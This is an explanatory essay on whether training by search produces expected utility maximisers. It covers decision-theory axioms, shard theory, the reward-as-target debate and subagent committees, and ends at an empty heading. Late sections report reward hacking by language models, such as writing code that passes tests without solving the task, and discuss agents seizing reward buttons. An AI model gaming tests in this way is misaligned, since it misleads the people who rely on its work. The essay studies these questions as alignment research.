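# Search, Design and Expected Utility: Must a Capable Expected Utility Maximiser Be Designed?

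## The question, and what search, design and expected utility mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. An agent that decides this way is an expected utility maximiser. Economists have long used the model for consumers and investors, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use it for machines much more capable than people. These writers usually worry about a machine that maximises a utility function its makers got slightly wrong.

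Developers make today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks, rather than by writing down a utility function and a method for maximising it. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network in whatever direction improves its score on some measure. Natural selection produced humans in a loosely similar way. Both are forms of search, which generates many variants and keeps those that score better. The other way to make something is design, in which a designer builds a system from parts whose workings she understands and can explain the whole through those parts.

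Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, disagree about whether search would ever find an expected utility maximiser. On 27 December 2022, DragonGod, a pseudonymous computer science student in Britain who writes on the forum LessWrong, conjectured that search for general intelligence does not in general converge on expected utility maximisers. Explicit design, DragonGod suggested, might be the only way to get a generally capable one. DragonGod added that nobody knows how to design capable optimisers for rich environments, since people cannot design even an image classifier. DragonGod expressed uncertainty about these claims and warned that writing quickly might have made them sound too confident.

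In March 2023 DragonGod wrote, in the post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, that agents of this kind seem "unlikely to emerge from deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks. A month later, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* posed this as a question about gradient descent (the usual training method for neural networks) and natural selection. Other theorists think strong enough search will find goal-directed planners without anybody designing them. Still others think the danger from advanced AI is much the same whichever side is right.

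People in this debate often mean different things by "expected utility maximiser". Separating these meanings takes a little decision theory, but it resolves some of the disagreement.

### Utility, lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery, in decision theory, is any option with an uncertain result: a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. A job offer is a lottery in this sense, and so is a surgical operation. If a lottery L leads to outcome O₁ with probability p₁, to O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and u is the agent's utility function, then the expected utility of L is

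EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

Expected utility only makes sense if the distances between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has an example that amounts to a choice between two coin flips. The first coin yields a utility of 2 or 4, an average of 3, and the second yields 0 or 5, an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers only rank the outcomes, the 5 could just as well be a 10, because that outcome would still be ranked highest. The second coin would then average 5 and look better.

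The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure those distances using choices between lotteries. Suppose someone would most like a holiday in Cardiff, next in Bangkok, and least in Amsterdam. We can assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. We then offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until both options seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam were set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

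This method assumes that the person's choices are consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out four conditions, or axioms, that consistent choices must meet.

Completeness requires that an agent facing any two lotteries either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. This is a stronger condition than it sounds, because an agent could also have no view, which is different from being indifferent. The Stanford entry asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and will not trade it for the other. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping cost nothing, and would accept any swap that included an extra penny. The agent that refuses to trade wastes nothing, but no utility function over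 pizza toppings fits its behaviour.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If the agent finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, then it also finds Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam. Someone with circular preferences might trade around the circle, pay a little at some step, and end up where they started with less money. This is the starting point of the exploitation argument, which is that capable agents will maximise expected utility because agents that don't can end up with a sure loss.

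Continuity requires that, given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, the agent finds some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. A person who would not accept any risk of death, however tiny, to get two scoops of ice cream instead of one breaks this axiom.

The last axiom is independence. If an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, it also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home. The chance of staying at home is the same in both flips, so it should not affect the preference. Most rival theories of choice under uncertainty drop or weaken this axiom, and economists have found people breaking it in laboratory experiments.

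Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Conversely, anything that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. For a finite set of outcomes, the proof is much like the holiday example. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity guarantees that every outcome in between has matching odds, and independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching odds. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

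The theorem is about the existence of a function. It does not imply that the agent has this function in its head or does any arithmetic. How much the theorem implies about an agent's mind depends on what "preference" means. Some economists hold that a preference is only a disposition to choose. On that reading completeness is guaranteed, because an agent faced with two options will end up with one or the other. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may lack such a judgement. A second entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, separates the normative use of the theory (how people should decide) from the descriptive use (how they do decide). The debate about AI requires a prediction of how systems that nobody has built yet will decide, which cannot be derived from the axioms or the proof without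 further premises about how people make those systems.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. Action 1 has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 units of utility, and otherwise gives an outcome worth 0. Action 2 gives an outcome worth 40 for certain. An expected utility maximiser computes 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for action 1 and takes it because 50 is more than 40. A much simpler device, a table with the single entry "action 1", also takes action 1. Someone who saw only the two choices could not tell which came from the calculation.

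If the chance of the large prize falls to 30%, the maximiser calculates an expected utility of 30 for action 1 and 40 for action 2, so it switches to action 2. The table still lists action 1, so the device takes action 1 and gets 10 fewer units of expected utility.

A longer table would fix this failure. Its builder could store the right action for every whole percentage from 0 to 100, which takes 101 entries: "action 2" below 40%, "action 1" above 40%, and either one at exactly 40%, where the two tie. If the prize can also take 101 different values, the table needs 10,201 entries, and with six such quantities it needs more than a trillion. The calculation handles all of these cases in the same few steps. A table gives the right action without comparing alternatives because whoever or whatever filled it in compared them earlier. Behaviour is called amortised when training has stored good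 responses in a system, which then produces them without comparing alternatives.

People tend not to distinguish three claims when they call a system an expected utility maximiser. The first is only that an observer can describe its behaviour as maximising, which is true of a sufficiently long table. The second is that the system itself computes expected utilities and acts on the comparison, which the maximiser in the example does and the table does not. The third is that the system has a particular kind of goal. DragonGod calls this strong coherence, meaning that the system decides, at least approximately, by maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world, where a state is a snapshot of the world at one moment.

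A system can compute expected utilities and still lack strong coherence. For example, a household robot might plan carefully by comparing the likely results of everything it could do, but score those results by tidiness in the kitchen and by quiet in the nursery. It does not use the same fixed utility function in both rooms. *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* argues that people and animals are more like this robot than like the textbook maximiser, because they have context-dependent values, which are learned influences on decisions that are active only in some situations. Proponents of shard theory call these influences shards.

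Decision theorists mostly use expected utility to describe choices, not to explain how they are made. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* presents it as a standard for judging the results of decision procedures, and explicitly not as a procedure. Rational people "merely act as if" they maximise it. That is sensible for a theory of rational choice, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to conclude from it that a future machine will have dangerous goals, because almost any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility.

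The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed why in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any agent at all, and suppose one knows its policy, the full rule for what it does after every possible history of the world. Write h for a history and a for an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps the agent collects 10 units of this utility, while any other course of action would yield at most 9. So the agent maximises U perfectly, whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility perfectly in this sense, yet neither seems to want anything. No one can exploit them either, since it is hard to say what would count as a loss for a robot that only twitches. U also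 doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because one must know its complete behaviour before writing U down.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still useful. Shah points out that most of its axioms are about probabilities, and that it can guide the actions of an agent which already has probabilistic beliefs and a full set of preferences. It stops constraining behaviour when the "outcomes" are whole histories and the only evidence is what the agent did. In a world without chance, the axioms then reduce to transitivity, which an observer can always satisfy by ranking the history that happened above those that did not.

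The claim that an agent maximises utility regains some content if the utility function is restricted to states. Wentworth gives the case of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. No function that assigns one number to each city can produce both choices, but a function over whole journeys can. Behaviour like this traveller's would therefore refute the claim that an agent maximises a fixed utility function over cities.

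How much this restriction rules out depends on how states are defined. Wentworth also shows that one can split "New York" into "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", after which the two preferences no longer conflict. If one keeps splitting until each state includes its entire past, states become histories again, and Shah's trivial function works as before. Under any definition of a state, a function that gives every state the same number makes all actions tie, so every behaviour counts as maximising. Strong coherence therefore needs a utility function that varies across states, and the states must be specified without first looking at the behaviour. DragonGod's wording moved in this direction. An earlier version had "a simple unitary utility function", and after a reader asked what that meant, the later version had a single fixed function over states. One reply in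 the discussion of the question calls utility functions over histories useless, for the reason Shah gives.

Shah concludes only that an agent's intelligence does not imply that it has goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent machine that ignores its own knowledge and just twitches, and accepts that people may well build goal-directed machines for practical reasons. Shah also expects that an agent with an explicit utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple and simple functions tend to amount to goals. The research group AI Impacts agrees on the central point in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, where one heading reads "Coherence is consistent with any behavior". But Katja Grace, a researcher at the group, argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed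 behavior* (2021) that coherence arguments still imply some push towards goals.

DragonGod's conjecture is trivially false as a claim about description, because any behaviour, including that of a system produced by search, fits some utility function over histories. It is only interesting as a claim about strong coherence. Whether trained systems compute the expected results of their actions is a separate question, since they could do so even if the conjecture is right.

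### Search and design

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* gives the most developed account of the difference between searching for a system and designing one. Flint is mainly interested in when people are entitled to trust something they have made, but the account also makes clear what designing a maximiser would involve.

Flint's main example is a program that sorts lists of whole numbers from smallest to largest. Suppose the program must never fail, because a single wrong answer would kill people, and suppose the engineer has never come across a sorting algorithm. She could train a neural network or write the code herself. Training looks attractive because she knows exactly what a sorted list is, so she can grade every answer perfectly and generate as many practice lists as she likes. But even if the network passed every test, Flint would not deploy it. Her tests only cover lists up to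 some length and numbers up to some size, and the tests alone give her no grounds for confidence beyond those limits. To become confident, she would have to feed in examples, trace how each number moves through the layers, write fragments of ordinary code that match what the parts seem to do, and assemble the fragments until she could judge whether the whole is a correct sorting method. If she wrote the code herself, she would already have needed most of that understanding to write it.

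Flint explicitly chose sorting because it has a known direct solution. Nobody would train a network for it in practice. The example isolates what makes an engineer trust a solution, and search does not provide this.

Design, on this account, alternates between construction and factorisation. Construction is putting materials together to see what works. Factorisation is reorganising the result into pieces, each with a short, true description that lets a person use the piece without remembering its insides. A carpenter can know that a length of timber will bear a load and that a saw will cut it at an angle without knowing how the sawmill operates. A programmer who uses a database knows that one command adds a row to a table and another retrieves it, though "row" and "table" are simplifications of what happens in the computer's memory. Flint calls a piece together with its simple and accurate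 story an abstraction layer. Designers treat the story as part of the product from the start, and shape the piece so that the story will be true of it.

Programmers who construct without factorising end up with code that nobody can follow. They then forget how the parts work, introduce errors, and fall back on trial and error. Factorising too early causes a different problem. Programmers design an elaborate scheme of components before they understand the problem, and the scheme turns out not to fit, because they could only have learned what the materials are like by constructing something.

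Search involves only construction. An engineer specifies a measure of success, and a computer tries candidates, possibly millions, and keeps those that do well. No step breaks a candidate into parts with true and simple descriptions, and none is needed, because the score does not depend on whether people can understand the result. Flint expects the products of search to be hard to understand by default. Of all possible programs that run, very few are tidy, so a process that ignores tidiness will almost certainly produce an untidy one. Even if training began from a well-organised network, each adjustment would probably make it a little less organised.

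That last argument is a counting argument, so it depends on how the search process samples networks. If training reached orderly networks more easily than their small number suggests, the products of search might be easier to understand than Flint expects. Flint leaves some room for this, saying that trained networks are not built from abstraction layers "nearly to the extent" that designed artefacts are.

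Search has a clear advantage in what it can make. Computers have automated search, so more computing power allows more of it, while design still runs at the speed of human understanding. When Flint was writing, nobody knew how to design a program that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, although training one was routine. DragonGod similarly argues that people cannot hand-write an algorithm as accurate as AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012. Flint proposes automating design until it can compete with search.

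Many working systems are mixtures, with trained networks inside hand-written code. Still, the contrast between search and design shows what the second half of DragonGod's conjecture involves. To design an expected utility maximiser in the full sense, engineers would need a written utility function, a model of the world that predicts the results of actions, and a method for comparing those results. They would also need to be able to explain each of these simply and accurately. For two actions and a known probability, they could do this in an afternoon. For the world at large, predicting results is at least as hard as recognising pictures, and engineers turned to search to solve problems like that.

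### Gradient descent and natural selection

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what output it gives for each input. Gradient descent begins with roughly random weights. The computer runs the network on some examples and calculates a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs were. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a slight change in each weight. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. Each step changes w to w − η·(dL/dw), where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with one weight, w, that starts at 0 and has a loss of (w − 3)². The loss is 9 and the gradient is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 1.08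 and the loss to about 3.69. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once and estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why it is called stochastic gradient descent. In Flint's terms, calculating the loss and its gradient is the evaluation, and moving the weights is the construction.

Natural selection works on populations. Organisms differ from one another and pass some of the differences on to their offspring, and variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common. New variants arise by mutation and by the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction, and mutations do not occur more often because they would be useful. Given time, a small advantage is enough for a variant to become the majority. Suppose one variant leaves 1% more offspring per generation than its rival and starts as 1% of a very large population that reproduces without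 sex. The ratio of the variant to its rival grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so, ignoring luck, the variant will make up 99% of the population after roughly 920 generations. Nobody chose the measure of success, and what helps an organism reproduce changes with the climate, its predators, its diseases and the rest of its own species.

Gradient descent and natural selection differ more as search methods than the usual analogy suggests. Gradient descent typically adjusts a single candidate, and at each step it computes which way to change every weight. Natural selection works on many candidates at once, guided only by differences in how many offspring survive. Gradient descent also directly sets the weights that produce a network's behaviour, whereas natural selection acts on behaviour through genes. Those genes guide the growth of a brain that then learns from its surroundings for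 years, so much of what an adult human wants was never in the genes. Finally, developers choose the loss and the examples used in gradient descent, and can change both quickly. Because of these differences, evidence about human minds is only indirect evidence about trained networks.

The similarity between the two matters more for the conjecture. Both score a system on what it does, apart from small penalties that developers sometimes add for large weights. In the earlier choice between a 50% chance of 100 and a certain 40, if the odds stay the same throughout training, the one-entry table and the maximiser get the same score, and search favours neither. If the odds vary, the one-entry table falls behind, but a network that has learned "action 1 whenever the chance is above 40%" still ties with the maximiser without calculating any utilities. If the prizes vary as well, this rule also fails.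 The more varied the situations, the harder it is to score well with stored rules, and the greater the advantage of a general calculation.

So search could plausibly produce systems that work out the results of their actions. It is less obvious that search would give those systems one fixed utility function. The robot that plans for tidiness in the kitchen and for quiet in the nursery would get a perfect score in any training that rewarded tidiness in kitchens and quiet in nurseries, so that training would not push it to merge the two goals.

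## The view that only design would give an expected utility maximiser

DragonGod's post of December 2022 mostly listed doubts. *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, published the following spring, gave the argument. Its first premise is that search gives intelligent systems context-dependent values, whereas strong coherence would need a single fixed goal. Its second is that a system with context-dependent values would not remake itself into an expected utility maximiser. If both hold, capable systems neither start out strongly coherent nor become so later. DragonGod concluded that more training or larger models would not change this.

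DragonGod grants that people can write programs with a fixed goal for simple virtual environments, but argues that every sophisticated system that copes with the real world came from search. Search keeps the computations that correlated with good scores in the past, and the finished system runs them again in similar circumstances. DragonGod calls the resulting values malleable. To support the premise about systems remaking themselves, DragonGod imagines a pill that turns people into expected utility maximisers, and would refuse it because it would destroy most of what a person now values.

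The account of how values form comes from shard theory. Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, published it in 2022 as a theory of human values. The theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. Turner and Pope think human brains learn partly in this way. DragonGod extended their theory to all kinds of search, including natural selection.

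CHAI's short summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This step is called credit assignment. After enough smiles, the person has a friendship shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active around friends. Filan (2023) opened an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one utility function or have a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

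### One agent through six episodes

A toy example shows how reward could produce a context-dependent value. A cleaning robot comes across litter and either picks it up or drives on. It has three detectors, for litter, for kitchen tiles and for nursery carpet. Each detector has a weight that starts at 0, and the robot adds up the weights of the detectors that are on. If the total is z, it picks up the litter with probability

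p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which is 50% when z is 0 and approaches 100% as z grows. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for picking up litter in the kitchen. In the nursery, where the noise would wake a baby, the trainer gives a reward of 1 for driving on. Anything else earns 0.

REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for this kind of training, adds η·R·(1 − p) to each active weight if the robot picked up the litter and subtracts η·R·p if it drove on. R is the reward and η is the learning rate, here 0.5. Six episodes might go as follows.

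| Episode | Room | Action | Reward | Chance of picking up in kitchen afterwards | Chance of picking up in nursery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchen | Drives on | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Kitchen | Picks up | 1 | 62% | 56% |
| 3 | Kitchen | Picks up | 1 | 71% | 61% |
| 4 | Kitchen | Picks up | 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 5 | Nursery | Drives on | 1 | 70% | 49% |
| 6 | Nursery | Drives on | 1 | 65% | 37% |

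The robot earns no reward in the first episode, so the weights stay at 0. The next three episodes raise the weights for litter and tiles equally. The habit therefore spreads to the nursery at about half strength, because the litter detector is on there and the tile detector is off. The two nursery episodes then lower the litter weight and push the carpet weight below zero. The final weights are about 0.59 for tiles, −0.56 for carpet and 0.02 for litter. This is a very simple shard. Litter alone now makes almost no difference to the robot's behaviour, which depends on the room.

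A single utility function could give points for both a tidy kitchen and a quiet nursery, and a robot maximising it would be strongly coherent. It would pick up litter in the kitchen and drive on in the nursery every time. After six episodes the trained robot still often does otherwise, but with enough further training it would almost always do the same, and an observer could hardly tell the two apart. They would still differ if something in one room affected the other, for example if picking up litter in the kitchen woke the baby next door. The maximiser would take the baby's waking into account whichever room it was in, but the trained robot would not, because its carpet detector is off in the kitchen.

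But the trainer could withhold the reward for noisy work in the kitchen and give the robot a detector for sleeping babies, and the robot would learn to take the baby into account there too. So values stay tied to contexts only where the trainer does not penalise the inconsistency. We also cannot infer from the example whether large networks learn like this, because a robot with three weights is too small to contain an inner planner, and all its behaviour is amortised.

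### What a trained agent wants

The robot has no detector for reward, which only affects how much the weights change. Turner made this point about reinforcement learning in general in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022, published under the name TurnTrout). He argues that training does not, in general, produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza, without any pizza, over a pizza with no reward. Many people had assumed that an agent trained on reward would come to want reward once it was clever enough, and would then seize whatever button dispenses it.

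Turner's main case is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens computations about them. Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. Its training has never strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed, so it has no motive to press it. It even has a motive not to, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of binning rubbish. He thinks most people avoid artificially stimulating their own reward circuits for the same reason. They have learned to care about other things, such as their dogs, and would stop caring about them if they did it.

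One objection is that training keeps whatever gets more reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner answers that natural selection kept whatever spread genes, yet people do not treat spreading their genes as their overriding aim. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If agents get reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that want reward, the goal or red things will all score the same. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a reward optimiser is inevitable, but it gives no reason to think one is unlikely. For that, Turner relies on his claim that agents learn to think about the task before they learn to think about reward.

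There are also proofs that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimated value for every state and passes the value of rewarding states back, step by step, to the states that lead to them. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent that ran this algorithm to the end would set off to get it. Turner thinks these proofs are irrelevant to real agents because their conditions fail outside simple environments. One condition is that the agent tries every action at least once, which would soon kill a real agent.

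In 2023 he narrowed the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's policy directly without building a model to predict the results of its actions. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would seize the button, though he doubts that any real training approaches it. For agents that do use a model, he suspects the key factor is how much of their computation is search at the time of acting. His argument is therefore least certain for agents that plan a great deal, which are the ones most likely to be expected utility maximisers.

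Even if Turner is right about reward, DragonGod's conclusion does not follow. An agent could be indifferent to reward and still have one fixed goal, such as getting rubbish into bins everywhere. Turner expects that the computations for putting away rubbish would be active "in a broad range of situations" and would steer the robot towards a future with the rubbish put away. If the range were broad enough, the robot would be hard to distinguish from one with a fixed goal. DragonGod's conclusion also requires that learned values stay tied to the contexts in which they formed.

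### A committee that cannot be exploited

According to the exploitation argument, an agent with a mixture of values should be easy to cheat, and strong search should remove that weakness. DragonGod accepts part of this argument. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* includes Turner's remark that utility is a "measuring stick", which helps someone who cares about dogs and diamonds plan without wasting resources that could get them more of either. On this view, agents learn to avoid waste but do not replace their values with one function that they use in every context.

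Wentworth's agent that keeps whichever pizza it has is a counterexample to the exploitation argument. *Why Subagents?* (2019) generalises it to a committee that changes something only if no member objects. For example, John and David could form a committee of two that shares a pizza and can swap its topping when offered a trade. The utilities below come from a sequel, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with a colleague.

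| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The committee will swap mushroom for pepperoni because both members gain. It rejects every other swap. John vetoes any move to anchovy, and David vetoes any move away from it.

To exploit the committee, a swindler would need a series of trades that returns it to its original topping with less money. But both members gain from every swap the committee accepts. After any series of swaps, both members prefer the new topping to the original, so the two cannot be the same.

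No utility function fits these choices. The function would have to give pepperoni a higher number than mushroom. The committee will not swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction, so if we read that as indifference, the two must have equal numbers. The same goes for anchovy and pepperoni. But then mushroom and pepperoni must have equal numbers, which contradicts the first requirement. The argument needs the third topping because, with only two, we could say that the committee is indifferent and just wants a small payment for the bother of swapping.

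Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, though some preferences need more members than others. His main real-world example is financial markets. Each trader may maximise a utility function, but the market as a whole has none, because what it will accept depends on how past trades have spread wealth among the traders. He suggests that people also behave roughly like committees. His result does not cover choices that involve chance, and he leaves that case as a conjecture.

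The committee is a good answer to the claim that competition or natural selection must produce a single utility function, because a process that only selects against this kind of waste would not break up the committee. It supports shard theory less well, because each member has a fixed utility function and a permanent veto, while shards have more influence in some situations than in others. DragonGod thinks committees come "very close to being an ideal model of agency", but has also objected that people's preferences change over time and vary in strength with the context.

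Wentworth has since changed his mind about the committee, because Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, convinced him that its members could do better. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee can't trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because John blocks the first trade and David the second. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the members sign a contract before any offers arrive. With some probability John gives up his veto on the first trade, and with some probability David gives up his on the second. They choose the two probabilities so that the committee ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that the committee sometimes gets pepperoni when it would have had mushroom, so both members gain. If both give up their vetoes, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and a utility function can represent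 its preferences.

The sequel lists several weaknesses in this argument. The members might disagree about which offers are likely to come. They also never look ahead when they trade, so it is odd that they do when they sign the contract. Wentworth and his colleague suggest that a designer could look ahead for them, or that evolution or gradient descent could shape the preferences in advance. This is awkward for DragonGod, because it means search might complete an agent's preferences without the agent deciding to change itself.

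### From search to design

The claim that search does not in general converge on expected utility maximisers is weaker than the claim that only design can produce one. Gradient descent does not in general produce chess players, but it does when somebody trains a network on chess. Likewise, a developer who wanted a maximiser could reward an agent for making the same trade-offs in every room of the house, and that might work even if ordinary training never produces one. To establish the stronger claim, DragonGod would have to show that no measure of success would lead search to a maximiser, and nothing in shard theory shows this.

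The general form of the theory does not rule out inner planners either. DragonGod describes intelligent systems as running computations that accompanied good performance in the past. Comparing the likely results of several actions is one such computation if it raised scores often enough. Search would then keep it, and the system would still fit DragonGod's description. Only the narrower claim that each computation stays tied to situations like those in which it helped excludes maximisers, but planning is useful in very many situations.

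Some ways of making a maximiser are neither pure search nor design in Flint's sense. Engineers could place a trained network inside a hand-written loop that proposes plans, scores them by a fixed rule and carries out the best. They would understand the loop but not the network. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggested this to DragonGod, but called it inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea. A system with context-dependent values could also build a separate maximiser and leave its own values unchanged. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to build a competent one, and the commenter answered that people or AI systems might learn how within a few years.

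DragonGod also undermines the "only design" part of the view in a footnote to *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, which expresses the belief that learning is the only way to create capable systems that operate in the real world. If that is true, design would fail too. DragonGod should therefore either conclude that nobody will ever make a capable expected utility maximiser or give up the belief about learning.

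A more modest claim survives these objections, which is that training not set up to produce consistency across situations may well leave a system with context-dependent values. This matters because most training is of this kind, but it is a prediction about what usually happens, so it needs evidence from trained systems. DragonGod asked for such evidence in 2023, including examples of systems that become more coherent as they are trained longer or made larger.

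### Objections in the discussion

The most detailed objection in the comments on *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* was that coherence should spread within a mind. The commenter argued that if some parts of a mind happen to cooperate towards one result while the others interfere with each other, the cooperating parts will reach their result more efficiently and can then win over the rest. DragonGod replied that shards have no fixed weights, even among those that cooperate, so the others have nothing stable to join. The commenter was unconvinced, since a flexible system might implement consistent values on top of contextual ones. In the toy robot's case, whether coherence spreads seems to depend on the environment. If nothing in the kitchen affects the nursery, its two habits can coexist indefinitely. If noise carries through the wall, training could push them towards a common standard.

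The same commenter thought that humans are more coherent than other animals, and asked why the trend should stop with us. When DragonGod asked for reasons, the commenter admitted that this was mostly intuition, but suggested that people have a conscious outer loop with unusual power over their shards. Someone else cited a survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that suggests the opposite. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes how he enlisted 14 friends with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Some ranked 60 organisms, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The living things ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein warned that the judgements were subjective and came from a small group of similar people. The commenter also suspected that the raters had mistaken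 simple behaviour for coherence, since they put a single ant at the top for coherence and a human at the bottom.

Another reader proposed that people might value something fixed but too large to fit in their minds, so that their shifting values are partial views of it. DragonGod answered that no fixed utility function over states describes people's behaviour, so the problem is not that they fail to grasp one. This is more an assertion than a reply, and its truth depends partly on how finely one divides up the states. Another commenter supported DragonGod on the different ground that making inconsistent preferences consistent seems to be computationally hard. Even an agent that wanted to become coherent might therefore fail, though the commenter did not know whether an approximation would be easier.

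### Turner's view in 2025

Turner's essay on reward has remained controversial. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* cites the pseudonymous essayist gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the comments on *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, one reader accepted shard theory for very basic systems but wondered whether larger systems used for longer would develop higher-level goals.

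By 2025 there was also evidence from deployed language models, which sometimes got high scores by cheating. A coding model might, for example, write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. People call this reward hacking, and some took it as proof that the models seek reward. Turner disagreed in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argued that the term has covered two different behaviours since 2016. One is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly specified task. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the mechanism that computes it. He thought the behaviour seen so far was basically pure specification gaming, and named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the worst corner-cutter he had used.

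Reading a model's reasoning does not establish its motives either. Turner noted that when a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may only be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a way of talking about AI from its training text. He said that nobody knew how to test reliably why an AI had taken an action, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour. A commenter on the post doubted that the line between the two kinds of reward hacking is a natural one. If nobody can test for motives, cheating is equally weak evidence for and against the view that models are motivated by reward.

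Turner conceded more in a 2025 note to his original essay. In 2022 he had asked why a robot early in its training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. He now says he had not understood that language models can have such thoughts from the start, because they first learn to predict huge amounts of human text. He adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, "may well reinforce such thoughts".

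This matters because developers train their leading models in this order, first on text and then on reward. The essay also suggests that if an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own narrow set of computations, while thoughts about reward could gain strength from all of them. Such an agent would have one aim that is active in every context it trained in, which is much closer to strong coherence than DragonGod expects search to get. Turner replies that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks, and says the question "still comes down to empirics".

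## The view that search finds goal-directed planners by itself

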